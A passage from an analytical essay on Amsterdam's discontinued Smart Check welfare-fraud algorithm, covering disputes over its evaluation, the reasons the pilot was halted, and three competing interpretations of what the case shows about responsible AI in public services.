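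That may help explain why the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account. It says the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve because the sources describe the pilot differently. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a human reviewed each application at the same time. Randomly sending half the applications to caseworkers alone would have given the city a proper comparison.

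The published figures have other limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. The example with Dutch and non-Dutch applicants comes from an unspecified city dataset. The false negative rates are especially uncertain, because an application that neither the model nor a caseworker flagged counted as correct. Measuring how many problems both had missed would have required investigating a random sample of people whom nobody suspected, which is the kind of intrusion the city was trying to reduce.

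Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council agreed to end the project the following April. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the old process and selects cases better than staff do.

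### Three readings of the result

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the case as a failure of responsible AI, arguing that Amsterdam followed every recommendation and still ended up with a system that was biased and no more effective than its caseworkers. This seriously challenges the belief that a thorough process produces a fair system. But the city also launched a model with a threshold that didn't suit the population, corrected for one kind of bias, and overruled the body that represented the people affected. A more careful team might have avoided some of these mistakes. The case refutes the idea that bias tests and consultants are enough, but it can't establish that no city could build an acceptable model.

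A more favourable reading is that responsible AI worked, because the city tested the system, found the problem and stopped after a few months on the basis of its own data. Comparison with other governments supports this reading. The tax authority wrongly demanded repayment of childcare benefits for six years. Sweden's social insurance agency suspended its fraud model only after journalists and the data protection authority had intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

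However, the stopping condition was poorly designed. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Neither an imperfect model nor the caseworkers could meet that condition. A usable condition would have named the measure of bias, the groups to compare and the largest acceptable gap between them before the pilot began. Without one, the decision depended on how much criticism a politician was prepared to face. Groot Wassink later told the council that a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify.

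Critics such as de Zwart argue that the city gave the wrong answer to question zero, whether to use AI here at all. He would have preferred an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. Kersing's thesis on Rotterdam, *The Digital Welfare State* (2026), finds that enthusiasts for data in Dutch welfare overlooked the question of whether using it was necessary and desirable. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council raised that question in writing more than a year before the pilot.

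This reading explains the most. The city defined its problem as choosing the right people to investigate, which made a better selection method the obvious answer. If it had started from people who fall into debt because of a mistake on a form, it might have tried simpler forms, or a phone call before any investigation. IJmker wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. None of these ideas would have required the city to define fairness for an algorithm. But they remain untested, and de Zwart's alternative would also have had to search through personal data, in its case about people who had not asked the city for anything.

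Rejecting Smart Check also left the old process in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet doesn't dispute that the old system discriminates, and says the Council had always pointed this out. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.
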